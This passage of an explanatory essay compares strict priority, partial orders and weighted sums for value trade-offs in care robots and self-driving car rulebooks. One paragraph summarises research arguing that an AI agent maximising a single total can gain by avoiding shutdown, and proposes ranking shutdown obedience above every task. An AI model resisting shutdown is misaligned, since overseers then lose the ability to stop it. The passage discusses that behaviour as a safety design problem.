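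Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study that suggests the same thing. The dilemmas that participants rated as morally difficult were exactly the ones where the utilitarian and componentwise principles disagree. In these dilemmas, the utilitarian principle forbids an option because another has a higher total, even though the other is worse in at least one respect. If people simply looked up the higher value and acted on it, it is not obvious why these cases would feel hard.

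Rosen and colleagues argue that intent, empathy, stress and culture all affect how people judge trolley problems, citing research that includes a study of 70,000 people in 42 countries. Lindner and colleagues warn that people may also expect different decisions from a robot than from a human. A resident's own habits are therefore an imperfect guide to what she wants from her robot.

None of this shows how often one person would give the same ranking twice. Designers can check that for a particular resident by asking her again after a few weeks. If they keep only the rankings she gives both times, the result is a partial order. They can do the same for two people who disagree by keeping only the rankings both people give.

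### What people who disagree still share

Suppose a resident's son and daughter have each ranked the care robot's four values completely:

- The son ranks Life > Autonomy > Privacy > Comfort.
- The daughter ranks Life > Privacy > Autonomy > Comfort.

They agree on five of the six pairs and disagree about Autonomy and Privacy. The five rankings they share make up the care robot's diamond. Shared rankings always form a partial order, because if both people rank A above B and B above C, both must rank A above C, and neither ranks anything above itself.

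The siblings' rankings are the diamond's two linear extensions. So if the siblings agree on the digits and each uses their own ranking as a dictionary order, both can accept the priority rule's 112 verdicts.

Each additional person can remove shared rankings but can't add any, so the rankings are useful only to the extent that people already have similar priorities. Suppose a cousin, who thinks people should be free to take risks, ranks Autonomy > Life > Privacy > Comfort. The family would no longer agree that Life ranks above Autonomy, and the robot couldn't rule out the walk on the icy morning. Someone who reversed the son's order would leave the family with no shared rankings. If people ranked four values at random, two people would agree on three of the six pairs on average, and five people would all agree on fewer than one.

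Majority voting keeps more rankings but can produce a cycle. Suppose three relatives rank the lower values like this:

- Privacy > Comfort > Autonomy
- Comfort > Autonomy > Privacy
- Autonomy > Privacy > Comfort

Two of the three relatives put Privacy above Comfort, two put Comfort above Autonomy, and two put Autonomy above Privacy. Each relative's own ranking is consistent, but the majority's rankings form a cycle.

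A higher threshold prevents cycles. With four values, designers can safely rank one value above another if more than three-quarters of people do. In a care home with 20 residents, that means at least 16 votes. A cycle among four values contains at most four such rankings. If each ranking in a four-ranking cycle had more than 75% support, people would on average accept more than three of them, so at least one person would have to accept all four, which is impossible if everyone's rankings are consistent. A lower threshold is enough to rule out shorter cycles. Designers should then add any rankings that follow from chaining the adopted ones together, even if those got fewer votes.

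A gap in the order that comes from disagreement needs different treatment from one that exists because a single person can't rank two values. The son and daughter each have a definite ranking of Autonomy and Privacy, so neither sees the two values as incomparable, on a par or vaguely related. Learning more about trackers might not change either one's mind. The designers need to know whose ranking should count.

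Everyone who uses a shared lobby has some claim to a say in how its robot ranks values, but a robot in one person's home is different. Louis doesn't want his robot to call his daughters-in-law whenever he falls, but they do. If the designers kept only the rankings that all of them share, his relatives could veto any ranking he gave the robot, even one that concerned only his own privacy.

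## How do self-driving cars use partially ordered rules?

A self-driving car shares the road with people who never chose it, so its priorities can't come from one resident or one family. They have to combine traffic law, ethics and local custom, which often conflict. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy proposed expressing these priorities as a rulebook, a set of rules ranked by a preorder. Each rule measures how badly a trajectory violates it, where a trajectory includes the movements of the car and everyone around it.

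### Rules that measure violations

A rule in a rulebook returns a number, with 0 for full compliance and larger numbers for worse violations, whereas the care robot's bitstrings record only whether an option respects a value. Censi and colleagues use a speed limit of 45 km/h to show why the degree of violation matters. If the rule returned 1 for any speeding, a car that had to exceed the limit for a moment would have no reason to slow down again. A rule that returns the time spent above 45 km/h gives the car a reason to slow down, and multiplying that time by the largest excess speed also penalises going much too fast. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible.

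The format has no category of forbidden trajectories. Sometimes every available outcome is terrible, and the car must still pick the least bad one.

To compare two trajectories x and y, let r(x) be the degree to which x violates rule r, and let r′ ≻ r mean that rule r′ has strictly higher priority than r.

x is at least as good as y ⇔ for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ ≻ r with r′(x) < r′(y)

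Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less. It is strictly better if y is not also at least as good as x. This is the priority rule with violations in place of merits, so smaller numbers are better.

### A dog in the road

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of two incomparable rules. Suppose a rulebook has four rules called People, Animals, Property and Lane. The first three measure harm to what they name, and Lane measures the seconds spent outside the lane. People ranks highest and Lane lowest, with Animals and Property between them, unranked relative to each other. The diagram of this ordering is the same diamond as the care robot's.

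A dog runs in front of the car on a narrow road. A fence stands on one side, and a cyclist is approaching on the other.

| Trajectory | People | Animals | Property | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake in lane | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Swerve into the fence | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Brake and edge over, brushing dog and fence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swerve towards the cyclist | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

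Swerving towards the cyclist is worse than all four alternatives. Each alternative harms the dog or the fence more, but does better on the People rule, which outranks the rules protecting the dog and the fence. Braking in lane is better than keeping going because it harms the dog less and does equally well on every other rule.

The other five pairs are incomparable. For example, hitting the fence spares the dog, while braking in lane spares the fence, and the two trajectories do equally well on People, the only rule that could justify either violation. Braking in lane, hitting the fence, and edging over are therefore the three maximal, or undominated, trajectories.

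Wongpiromsarn proves that any alternative to an undominated trajectory that does better on one rule must do worse on another that does not rank lower. An engineer explaining why the car braked in lane can point out that sparing the dog would have meant damaging the fence, and that the rulebook does not rank dogs above fences. That explains why braking was permissible, but not why the car braked instead of edging over.

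Censi and colleagues work through a similar diamond for a car that meets an obstacle. Not getting stuck ranks highest and taking a short path ranks lowest. Lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle sit between them, unranked against each other. Squeezing past within the lane and crossing the lane boundary by the shorter of two routes are both undominated. Censi and colleagues welcome this gap in the ranking because it leaves the software free to settle details that nobody cares about. None of the philosophical readings of a gap covers designers who leave two rules unranked because either result would suit them. That attitude is reasonable for lane markings and clearance, but many people would care a good deal whether the car hit the dog or the fence.

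### Which changes keep earlier verdicts?

Traffic laws in different places have much in common, so Censi and colleagues want engineers to write a shared base rulebook and adapt it to each place. They prove that three kinds of change preserve every strict verdict of the original:

- ranking two rules that were previously unranked
- merging two rules of equal rank into one, by a formula that increases whenever either violation does
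- adding a new rule below all the existing ones

Suppose one country ranks Animals above Property and another does the reverse. With the dog in the road, cars in the first country swerve into the fence, while cars in the second brake in their lane. In both countries, swerving towards the cyclist is the worst choice, and braking is better than driving on.

The restriction on new rules matters because a new rule's position in the rulebook determines whether it can change earlier verdicts. Suppose braking in lane ranks above keeping going, and a city then adds a rule against hard braking, which braking in lane violates. At the bottom of the rulebook, the new rule can break ties but can't change that ranking. At the top, it reverses the ranking. If the city leaves the rule unranked against the others, the two actions become incomparable, so neither ranks above the other.

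If engineers put passenger comfort in the shared rulebook, they would have no permitted place for a law about which side of the road to drive on, because that law can't rank below comfort. They can avoid this by adding rules in order of importance, with shared safety rules first, then national law, then the manufacturer's preferences. They can also put "keep to the legal side" in the shared rulebook and let each country specify the side.

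These limits let a regulator delegate to a manufacturer, because a manufacturer that makes only the three permitted changes can't overturn any strict verdict the regulator has approved. Censi and colleagues think national regulations should set the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate, since engineers should not decide them alone.

One of their own experiments shows how a change that is not on the list can alter what the car does. They gave the planner of a test car, a Renault Zoe, two simulated vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead and moved slowly towards it, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. With a single rule that measured the speed of any collision, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake. The team then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions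 for which the car would be at fault above avoiding those caused by others. This time the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic.

Splitting a rule is not a permitted change, and here it reversed the ranking of the choices. By the original measure, the new choice is worse because the car hits the other vehicle at a higher speed. A company might want to limit its liability this way, but the people in both vehicles could reasonably object.

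### Does equal rank mean a weighted sum?

A preorder lets rules share a rank. Under the standard definition, the car still can't trade off violations of such rules against each other, because only a strictly higher rule can outweigh a violation. If Animals and Property shared a rank, hitting the fence and braking in lane would still be incomparable. Censi and colleagues state that two rules of equal rank, taken alone, give the componentwise order.

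In the March 2026 paper on trajectory evaluation, Wongpiromsarn writes that weighted approaches correspond to rules of equal importance. Wongpiromsarn repeats the claim in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (September 2026), writing that weighted formulations amount to placing all rules at equal rank. Yet both papers keep the definition that requires a strictly higher rule.

The claim and the definition are inconsistent as written. The March paper notes that two trajectories are equivalent only if they violate every rule to the same degree. A weighted sum doesn't require this, so with equal weights it would tie a trajectory that scores 4 on Animals and 0 on Property with one that scores 0 on Animals and 4 on Property.

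The claim becomes true if the designers also merge the equally ranked rules, which is the second of the permitted changes. Censi and colleagues allow any sum with positive weights, but equal rank does not say which weights to use, and the weights determine what the car does:

| Merged rule | Brake in lane | Edge over | Hit the fence | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals + Property | 3 | 2 | 4 | Edge over |
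| 4 × Animals + Property | 12 | 5 | 4 | Hit the fence |
| Animals + 4 × Property | 3 | 5 | 16 | Brake in lane |

The software will therefore balance two rules that a designer has marked as equal only if someone has also supplied the weights.

Under the standard definition, equal rank still differs from incomparability in one respect. Rules of equal rank must have the same rules above and below them. For example, if People outranks Animals, and Animals and Property are equal, then People must also outrank Property. If Animals and Property are incomparable, designers who want People to outrank Property have to add that ranking separately.

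*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses a third method. It doesn't allow incomparable rules, so for any two rules, either one ranks higher or they rank equally. Among equally ranked rules, it compares trajectories by their largest violation. In the dog example, the largest violations are 3 for braking, 1 for edging over and 4 for the fence, so the method chooses edging over. However, taking the maximum is not a permitted merger. If two trajectories both score 3 on Animals, but one also scores 2 on Property, the maximum is 3 for both, and the earlier preference for the less harmful one is lost.

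### Filling the gaps before the car drives

Rulebooks can leave some rules unranked, but planning software usually needs a complete ranking. Censi and colleagues describe a process in which developers resolve the ambiguities in a rulebook until it is a total order, and only then pass it to the planner. In this process, the partial order is useful to the people who agree on the rules, but the car uses only the total order.

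In the September paper, Wongpiromsarn also converts the rulebook into a total order before searching for the best policy. No policy beats the one found under the original rulebook, because any that did would also beat it under the total order.

Filling gaps in the partial order by ranking the rules is safe, but it can exclude reasonable compromises. In the dog example, the rules have only two total orders. If Animals ranks ahead of Property, the car hits the fence, which is the only way to leave both the cyclist and the dog unharmed. If Property ranks ahead of Animals, the car brakes in lane. Neither order selects edging over, even though that option is undominated and does only slight harm to animals or property. A weighted sum with equal weights does select it, but only because someone has decided how much damage to a fence is equivalent to a given amount of harm to a dog.

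### Choosing priorities from human judgements

Developers who need a total order could take it from people's judgements about driving. Kevin Chang, Beyazit and colleagues tested this in *ScenicRules* (February 2026), as part of a benchmark for driving software. They collected 19 rules from earlier work and calculated that these could be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways. To make the problem manageable, they sorted the rules into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort, and ranked the groups.

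The format allows groups to be unranked, but in the comparison with human judgements Chang and colleagues used a single chain:

1. Safety-critical rules, such as avoiding collisions
2. Road compliance, such as staying on the correct side
3. Safety-enhancing rules, which promote safer and smoother traffic
4. Social interpretability, or being predictable to other road users
5. Precautionary measures

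The rules for progress and comfort were left out because the dataset did not suit them. The dataset contains 92 driving scenarios, each with several possible trajectories and people's preferences between pairs of trajectories.

| Method | Agreement with people's preferences |
|---|---|
| The chain of groups | 80.9% |
| The chain, with thresholds such as minimum clearance tuned to the data | 81.8% |
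| Best earlier model trained on the data (a random forest) | 82.3% |
| A separate chain for each scenario | 86.0% |

The first result is impressive because the list of priorities was not fitted to the data, and individual annotators agree with the overall preference only about 84% of the time. It suggests that a simple ranking captures most of what people think about these trajectories.

For the last result, Chang and colleagues kept the safety-critical group at the top and let an algorithm swap the other four groups whenever a swap improved the agreement. The algorithm needed only two rounds and did as well as trying every order, which isn't surprising because four groups have only 24 orders. The 86% measures how well a chain can fit preferences that people have already expressed in a scenario, not how well it would predict preferences in new scenarios. Even the best-fitting chains disagreed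 with people on about one pair in seven. Some of that disagreement is probably noise in the judgements, and some may come from people making trade-offs that no chain can express.

Swapping groups of rules goes beyond the permitted changes because it removes one ranking and adds its opposite, so it can reverse verdicts that a regulator has approved. Fixing the safety-critical group at the top limits these reversals, since no swap can override a strict preference based on its rules.

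In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car. Under the default chain, the best option was to change lanes to keep a distance from them, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course, so the algorithm put predictability above the clearance rules. Chang and colleagues suspect that people cared who had caused the problem, since the pedestrians had approached the car. If so, it would be better to measure only the clearance that the car itself gives up. Reordering the rule groups gives the right answer here, but for a reason that may not hold in other scenarios.

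How a rule measures violations can matter as much as where it ranks. When Chang and colleagues checked whether the car's centre, instead of its whole body, was on the correct side of the road, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell by about 2 percentage points. The theorem about permitted changes does not cover redefining a rule, so a regulator would have to approve the measurements as well as the ranking.

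The benchmark also scores driving software in simulation, using a method that hides any gaps in the rulebook's ranking. A car loses 2ᵐ points for breaking a rule, where m is the number of rules that rank below it. The scores never contradict the priority rule as long as each rule is either broken or kept, but like any points total, they must rank one trajectory above another or treat the two as equal. In the dog example, Animals and Property would each carry a 2-point penalty, so a car that hit only the dog would tie with one that hit only the fence, if neither left its lane.

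### Planning ten times a second

A moving car has little time to compare trajectories. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, July 2026) describes a planner that chooses a new trajectory ten times a second. Most of the team that built it worked at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. The planner uses model predictive control: it plans the next three seconds, carries out the first tenth of a second, and then plans again from wherever the car is by then.

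It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Any two families are comparable, because each belongs to a tier and the tiers are ranked in a single order. Within a tier, only the largest violation at each moment counts, much as in the 2021 method. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that this compares unlike quantities. The safety tier, for example, measures closeness to other road users in square metres and crossing the road edge in metres.

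Strict priority would require the planner to solve one optimisation problem per tier in every cycle, fixing the result for each tier before moving to the next. To save time, Hajieghrary and colleagues solve a single problem that adds up the squared violations, with weights running from 100,000,000 for safety down to 1 for efficiency. They call this a bias towards higher tiers, not strict priority, because a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a small violation in a higher one. Squaring greatly reduces the penalty for small violations, so with these weights, crossing the road edge by a millimetre adds the same penalty as being 10 metres short of the desired following distance.

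The researchers tested the planner in simulation on 150 scenarios recorded from real traffic. Without a time limit, it usually finished well within the 100 milliseconds available, but sometimes took several seconds. They then set it to stop after 90 milliseconds of computing and use the best solution found so far.

| Time to plan, in milliseconds | No limit | 90 ms limit |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 28 | 28 |
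| Mean | 78 | 40 |
| Slowest 1% took at least | 1,080 | 96 |
| Maximum | 5,740 | 104 |

About 12% of plans reached the limit. The test ran on a powerful laptop processor, and the computers in cars may be slower.

On 16 safety and traffic rules, the planner complied about as well on average as a replay of the human driver's recorded trajectory. But its compliance was 2.3 percentage points lower for the speed limit and 2.1 points lower for staying on the drivable surface, mainly in the hardest scenarios. The planner has no specific term for 12 of the 25 rules in the evaluation, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at pedestrian crossings. It did well on some of these partly because the situations rarely came up.

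### Keeping rules unranked during the search

A planner that keeps incomparable rules has to find every undominated trajectory, and the number of these can grow exponentially with the size of the map. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, August 2026) presents a faster search algorithm, RA\*pex. It accepts rules that are ranked, incomparable or equal in rank, and it treats equal rank in the standard way, without adding up violations.

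RA\*pex was tested on a road map with 321,270 locations and four rules, one of which outranked the other three, which were unranked among themselves. An earlier exact method finished none of the test routes within five minutes, while RA\*pex, also searching exactly, finished all but the three largest. It took under 5 seconds on the smaller searches and about a minute on searches that explored up to a million partial routes. These times can't be compared directly with the July planner's, because finding a route across a large map is a different task from planning three seconds of steering. But they are far too long for a decision that a car has to make ten times a second.

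RA\*pex can save more time by returning an approximate set of routes. In tests on random graphs with four rules and a tolerance of 1%, it ran up to 16 times as fast as an approximate version of the earlier method. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues guarantee that for every undominated route, the set contains one that is approximately at least as good. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a route that is within the tolerance on a higher rule can meet their definition however badly it violates a lower one.

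Suppose the tolerance is 10% and two routes both score 1 on the higher rule, but one scores 1 on the lower rule and the other scores a million. The second route is worse, yet the algorithm may return it instead of the first. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues acknowledge that the routes it returns need not be close to optimal. They considered a definition that would avoid this problem, but it breaks a property the algorithm relies on when it discards routes. The slower approximate method they compared it with guarantees that every route it returns is undominated.

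Even a perfect search would return several routes whenever important rules are unranked, and the car can follow only one of them.

### Rulebooks on real cars

The evidence that rulebooks have run on real cars comes from nuTonomy itself. Censi and colleagues report using rulebooks on the company's self-driving cars. They say its production code had about 15 rules in 2019, for cars that drove themselves within a limited area and set of conditions. They estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, arranged in about a dozen priority groups.

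This is a company's account of its own product. The company notes in a footnote that the functions described do not necessarily represent current or future products, and that the example rulebooks illustrate the philosophy but are not the ones in use. In the published experiments, the planner chose different trajectories under different rulebooks, which is good evidence that the method works on a test vehicle. The experiments don't show how often the priorities made a difference in traffic, or whether they made the cars drive more safely.

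The planners from 2026 don't fill that gap. Hajieghrary and colleagues say their paper does not describe any production system, and their simulation gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues tested their algorithm on maps and random graphs.

Chang and colleagues describe two real incidents. A Waymo car swerved out of its lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it, and a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret the first as putting collision avoidance above lane keeping, and the second as putting comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. But one incident isn't enough to tell how a car's software reached its decision. A weighted sum or a neural network trained on human driving could have produced the same swerve. To confirm that a car follows a rulebook, independent investigators would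 need to see the ranking and its measurements, then check what the car does in situations where a rulebook and a weighted sum would lead to different choices.

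## What does strict priority get wrong about amounts and risks, and do weights do better?

Rulebooks measure how badly a car violates each rule, but the comparison between two trajectories depends on which violation is larger, not on how much larger. The care robot's priority rule works the same way. Both give a higher value strict priority, so no amount of a lower value makes up for any loss of the higher one. A weighted sum takes amounts into account, but it lets enough of a minor good outweigh a major one.

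Gervois and colleagues use that second problem to argue for strict priority. A doctor can either treat a patient, which saves a life, or hand out chocolates to eleven patients. Each action gets one score for human life and one for the pleasure of eating chocolate. Treatment scores (10, 0), and handing out chocolates scores (0, 11), with 1 point per chocolate. A plain sum ranks the chocolates higher, 11 to 10. The componentwise order ranks neither action above the other. Strict priority, with life above chocolate, ranks treatment higher however many patients would get chocolates.

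Giving a life more points only delays the problem. If saving a life earns a million points, the chocolates still score higher once more than a million patients would enjoy them.

The example depends on how the pleasures are combined before the options are compared. Gervois and colleagues acknowledge that they combine eleven separate pleasures into a single score of 11, and that combining them differently could change the choice. If the score recorded only the largest pleasure any one patient gets, the chocolates would score (0, 1), and even a plain sum would pick the treatment. So people can reject the sum's answer without accepting strict priority. They might just think that small pleasures for different people don't add up to something as serious as a death.

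### When a tiny risk decides everything

The doctor's choice suits strict priority because a whole life is at stake, but a care robot mostly deals with small changes in risk. Suppose its designers replace the Life digit with the probability that the resident dies that day, and turning on a camera in her bathroom lowers this probability by one in ten billion. Under strict priority, the robot turns the camera on. Yet if everyone on Earth took a risk that small once, fewer than one person would die on average.

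The lower values would also almost never affect the choice, because they count only when two options tie on Life, and exact ties are very rare on a continuous scale. One option will probably be very slightly safer, even if only in the tenth decimal place. The designers left Autonomy and Privacy unranked, but ranking them would make almost no difference to the robot's choices.

The robot can't measure risks that precisely anyway. If its estimates are typically off by one in a hundred thousand, a difference of one in ten billion is almost no evidence of which option is safer, so the robot would be giving up the resident's privacy because of an estimation error.

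A robot that only minimised the risk of death would override her wishes whenever doing so made her even very slightly safer. A defender of strict priority could reply that the robot wouldn't neglect warmth and independence, because they help people live longer. But it would value them only as means to a longer life.

### Absolute rules when nobody is certain

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith make a more general version of this objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). They consider an absolute ban on killing innocent people. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. The ban protects him if he has no idea what he is doing but not if he means to kill them, and nobody can be sure which is true.

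If any chance of innocence protects the skier, the ban forbids shooting even someone who is almost certainly a murderer, but if only certain innocence protects him, the ban hardly ever applies. A limit between these extremes, such as allowing the shot when the chance of innocence is below 5%, is hard to apply to more than one shot. Suppose two skiers each threaten a different group, and each has a 4% chance of being innocent. The limit allows either shot alone but seems to forbid the two together, because the chance that at least one skier is innocent is nearly 8%.

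In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), Michael Huemer extends the argument to theories that rank some goods strictly above others, as the care robot's designers do. Suppose the designers allow any outing with a risk of death below 1 in 1,000. The resident wants to take a walk in the morning and another in the afternoon, each with a risk of 0.6 in 1,000. The robot allows both walks if it judges them separately, but refuses the plan if it judges the day as a whole, because the combined risk is about 1.2 in 1,000.

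Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008) that such bans protect individuals, each of whom has a separate claim not to be killed. On this view, there is no reason to add one skier's chance of innocence to the other's. This reply is plausible for the skiers, but it doesn't help with the walks, because both risks fall on the same person.

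Designers could instead give the resident a risk budget for a fixed period. That settles the question within any one period, but they have to choose the period's length, and a daily budget can give a different answer from a yearly one. Oddly, the robot may also refuse to let her take an afternoon walk because she took one that morning, even though she got home safely and the first walk didn't make the second more dangerous.

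### Ignoring small differences

The usual fix is to ignore differences in risk that are too small to matter, but such a threshold can easily produce a cycle. Gervois and colleagues mention ranking methods with thresholds among the frameworks they are studying.

Suppose the resident can wash at the sink, take a shower or have a bath. The robot scores each option for the risk of a serious fall, in thousandths, and for comfort:

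- Sink: risk 0, comfort 0
- Shower: risk 0.6, comfort 1
- Bath: risk 1.2, comfort 2

When two options differ in risk by less than 1, the robot ignores the difference and chooses the more comfortable one. It prefers the shower to the sink, because their risks differ by only 0.6 and the shower is more comfortable. It prefers the bath to the shower for the same reason. But the risks of the sink and the bath differ by 1.2, so the robot prefers the sink, which is less risky.

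Each option loses to another, so none is maximal, and the robot's choice depends on the order in which it compares them. If it compares the sink with the shower and then the winner with the bath, it chooses the bath. If it compares the shower with the bath and then the winner with the sink, it chooses the sink.

The designers could prevent such cycles by using fixed bands, treating all risks from 0 up to 1 as equal, all risks from 1 up to 2 as equal but worse, and so on. This works because each option stays in the same band whatever the robot compares it with. The sink and the shower are in the first band and the bath is in the second, so the shower ranks first, the sink second and the bath last.

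Grouping risks into bands creates a jump at the edge of each band, like the one at the threshold for a bitstring's digit. If one band ends at 1, a risk of 1.01 counts as worse than 0.99, and no amount of comfort can make up for the difference. A small error in the robot's estimate can therefore move an option across an edge and reverse the choice. Narrower bands create more of these edges. They also bring back the original problem of small differences in risk overriding comfort, because fewer options tie on risk.

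### Rulebooks with acceptable levels of risk

The two 2026 papers on risk-aware rulebooks set a limit for each rule. In Wongpiromsarn's March paper, the car first summarises the possible violations of a rule as a single number, called the risk. It then subtracts the acceptable limit and counts anything at or below the limit as zero:

excess risk = max(risk − limit, 0)

The car compares trajectories by their excess risks, using the usual rulebook definition. As with fixed bands, each trajectory's score doesn't depend on the other trajectories, and Wongpiromsarn proves that the comparisons can't form cycles. All trajectories within a higher rule's limit tie on that rule, so lower rules can now affect the choice.

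The March paper also proves that if at least one trajectory stays within every limit, the optimal trajectories are exactly those that do. These all rank equally under the rulebook, even if one is much less likely than another to hurt someone. Strict priority still applies above a limit, so if every option exceeds the limit for pedestrians, a difference of one in ten billion can again override all the lower rules.

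Designers can summarise the possible violations by their average, worst case, value at risk or conditional value at risk. Value at risk is the amount that the violation will not exceed with a chosen probability, such as 99%. Conditional value at risk is roughly the average of the violations beyond that amount, so it also reflects how bad the rare outcomes are.

The choice matters in the paper's example, where a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on the pavement. Someone might step into the road by accident. Others might cross if the car slows down, because they think it is giving way. The severity of a violation of the pedestrian rule is the square of the collision speed.

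| Manoeuvre | Chance of a collision | Average violation | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep going, but move over by 1 metre | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing down gently makes a collision ten times as likely but slightly less severe. It therefore has a worse average outcome than keeping going, but a better worst case.

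The rulebook ranks pedestrians first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort come below both and aren't ranked against each other. If designers tolerate a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car should keep going. If they tolerate less, it should move over if they accept a 1-metre deviation from the lane, and brake hard if they don't. Slowing down gently is best if they use the worst case, set the limit for pedestrians between 175 and 225, and don't accept that deviation.

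Each of the four manoeuvres is best under some combination of measure and limit, even though the ranking of the rules never changes. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best for everyone and presents the method as a way to explain such choices to regulators. The method can explain them only if regulators see the measures and limits as well as the ranking. Regulators should also ask how often the car will take each risk. If a car passed ten such groups a day and accepted a 0.1% chance of a collision each time, it would hit someone once every 100 days on average.

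Wongpiromsarn's September paper turns this method into a search for the best plan. The algorithm works through the rules in order of priority and keeps the plans that could still be best. If it runs out of time, it returns the best plan it has found. It also returns, for each rule, an upper limit on how much further that rule's excess risk could fall without raising the risk for any higher-priority rule above the level the search has already accepted. Wongpiromsarn proves that these limits hold whenever the search stops and, under further assumptions, shrink to zero as it continues.

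In a simulated test, a car had to merge into a gap on a motorway. The rules, from highest to lowest, covered collisions, hard braking by the car behind, a three-second gap to other vehicles, and comfort. The starting plan did not account for the other cars, but it already met the limits for collisions and the gap. The search brought the braking violation within its limit and cut the comfort violation from 0.60 to 0.40. Comfort could therefore affect the plan, as the limits are meant to allow.

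Some of those limits are generous. The three-second rule allows an average shortfall of up to two seconds in the worst tenth of cases. The top-ranked rule allows an average overlap between vehicles of 1.5 centimetres in the worst 5% of cases. Since the test used 200 simulated scenarios, a plan could meet that limit even if the cars collided in one of them and overlapped by 15 centimetres.

The search took about 50 milliseconds, excluding the time needed to evaluate the risks. It required about 370 evaluations, most of which would have required simulating all 200 scenarios. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces the simulations in practice, and that the proofs don't yet account for its errors. The proofs also assume a known limit on how fast risk can change from one plan to a similar one. The test used an estimate of that limit based on samples, plus a margin, so its guarantees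 are only as reliable as the estimate.

### Making one good infinitely more important

On an ordinary number scale, enough copies of a small amount always add up to more than a large one, which mathematicians call the Archimedean property. Strict priority does not fit on such a scale, because under it no number of chocolates outweighs a life. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that safe AI systems need non-Archimedean preferences.

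Benavoli and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that should shut down when someone presses a button, should neither prevent nor cause the button press, and should otherwise do its job well. An agent that maximises a single total can gain by avoiding shutdown if its task is valuable enough. Benavoli and colleagues propose a dictionary order in which the shutdown instruction comes before every task. What counts as better also depends on the instruction, so the agent should shut down when told to and stay on when told to stay on.

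Strict priority suits obeying shutdown instructions better than it suits avoiding risks of death, because the agent either obeys an instruction or doesn't. Most of the time nobody is asking it to shut down, so its options tie on the top value and it can choose the one that best serves its tasks. But the problem of tiny risks would return if designers scored the agent on its probability of obeying. A care robot might then refuse to vacuum because the noise could make it miss one instruction in ten billion.

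The argument for incomplete preferences is about how machines learn what people want. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues point out that people who have to choose between incomparable options may pick at random and sometimes contradict themselves. A machine can wrongly treat these contradictions as irrationality, and then it has less reason to defer to them. If the care robot learns from the resident's choices between tracked walks and unobserved afternoons, it should let her say she can't rank them.

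Incomplete preferences don't require strict priority, though. A person who can't rank a tracked walk against an unobserved afternoon might still be willing to trade a little safety for either.

### When weights can copy a ranking

Weights can reproduce a dictionary order if the scores are whole numbers with a known maximum. Suppose each of the care robot's four values has a score from 0 to 10, and the weights are 1,331 for Life, 121 for Autonomy, 11 for Privacy and 1 for Comfort. One extra point of Life adds 1,331 to the total. The other three values together can add at most 10 × (121 + 11 + 1) = 1,330, so they can never outweigh a point of Life. This extends the bitstring weighting of 8, 4, 2 and 1 to larger scores.

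If the number of chocolates has no maximum, no finite weight on life is large enough to ensure that a life always outweighs them. Even when every score has a maximum, a weighted sum can fail to reproduce strict priority if scores can differ by small fractions. With a weight of a billion on the probability of death, a difference of one in ten billion counts for only 0.1, so a single point of comfort outweighs it. Many people would prefer this result to the one strict priority gives.

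A robot with a limited set of plans may only need weights that pick the right plan, even if they don't reproduce the whole ranking. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues prove that such weights exist for any learning problem with finitely many situations and actions. Each alternative has a ratio of what the agent would gain on lower values to what it would lose on the top value. The weight on the top value must exceed the largest of these ratios, and a largest one exists because the problem is finite.

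One of their examples has four actions and three values, with the third value ranked highest, then the first, then the second. The actions score (5, 4, −1), (1, −2, 8), (4, 3, 8) and (5, 3, 2). Weights of 10, 1 and 100 rank the actions as the dictionary order does, with (4, 3, 8) at the top, and so do the much smaller weights 3, 1 and 4. Equal weights also choose (4, 3, 8) but move (1, −2, 8) from second place to last, so comparing only the chosen actions would not reveal the difference.

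### A car that learns from weighted rewards

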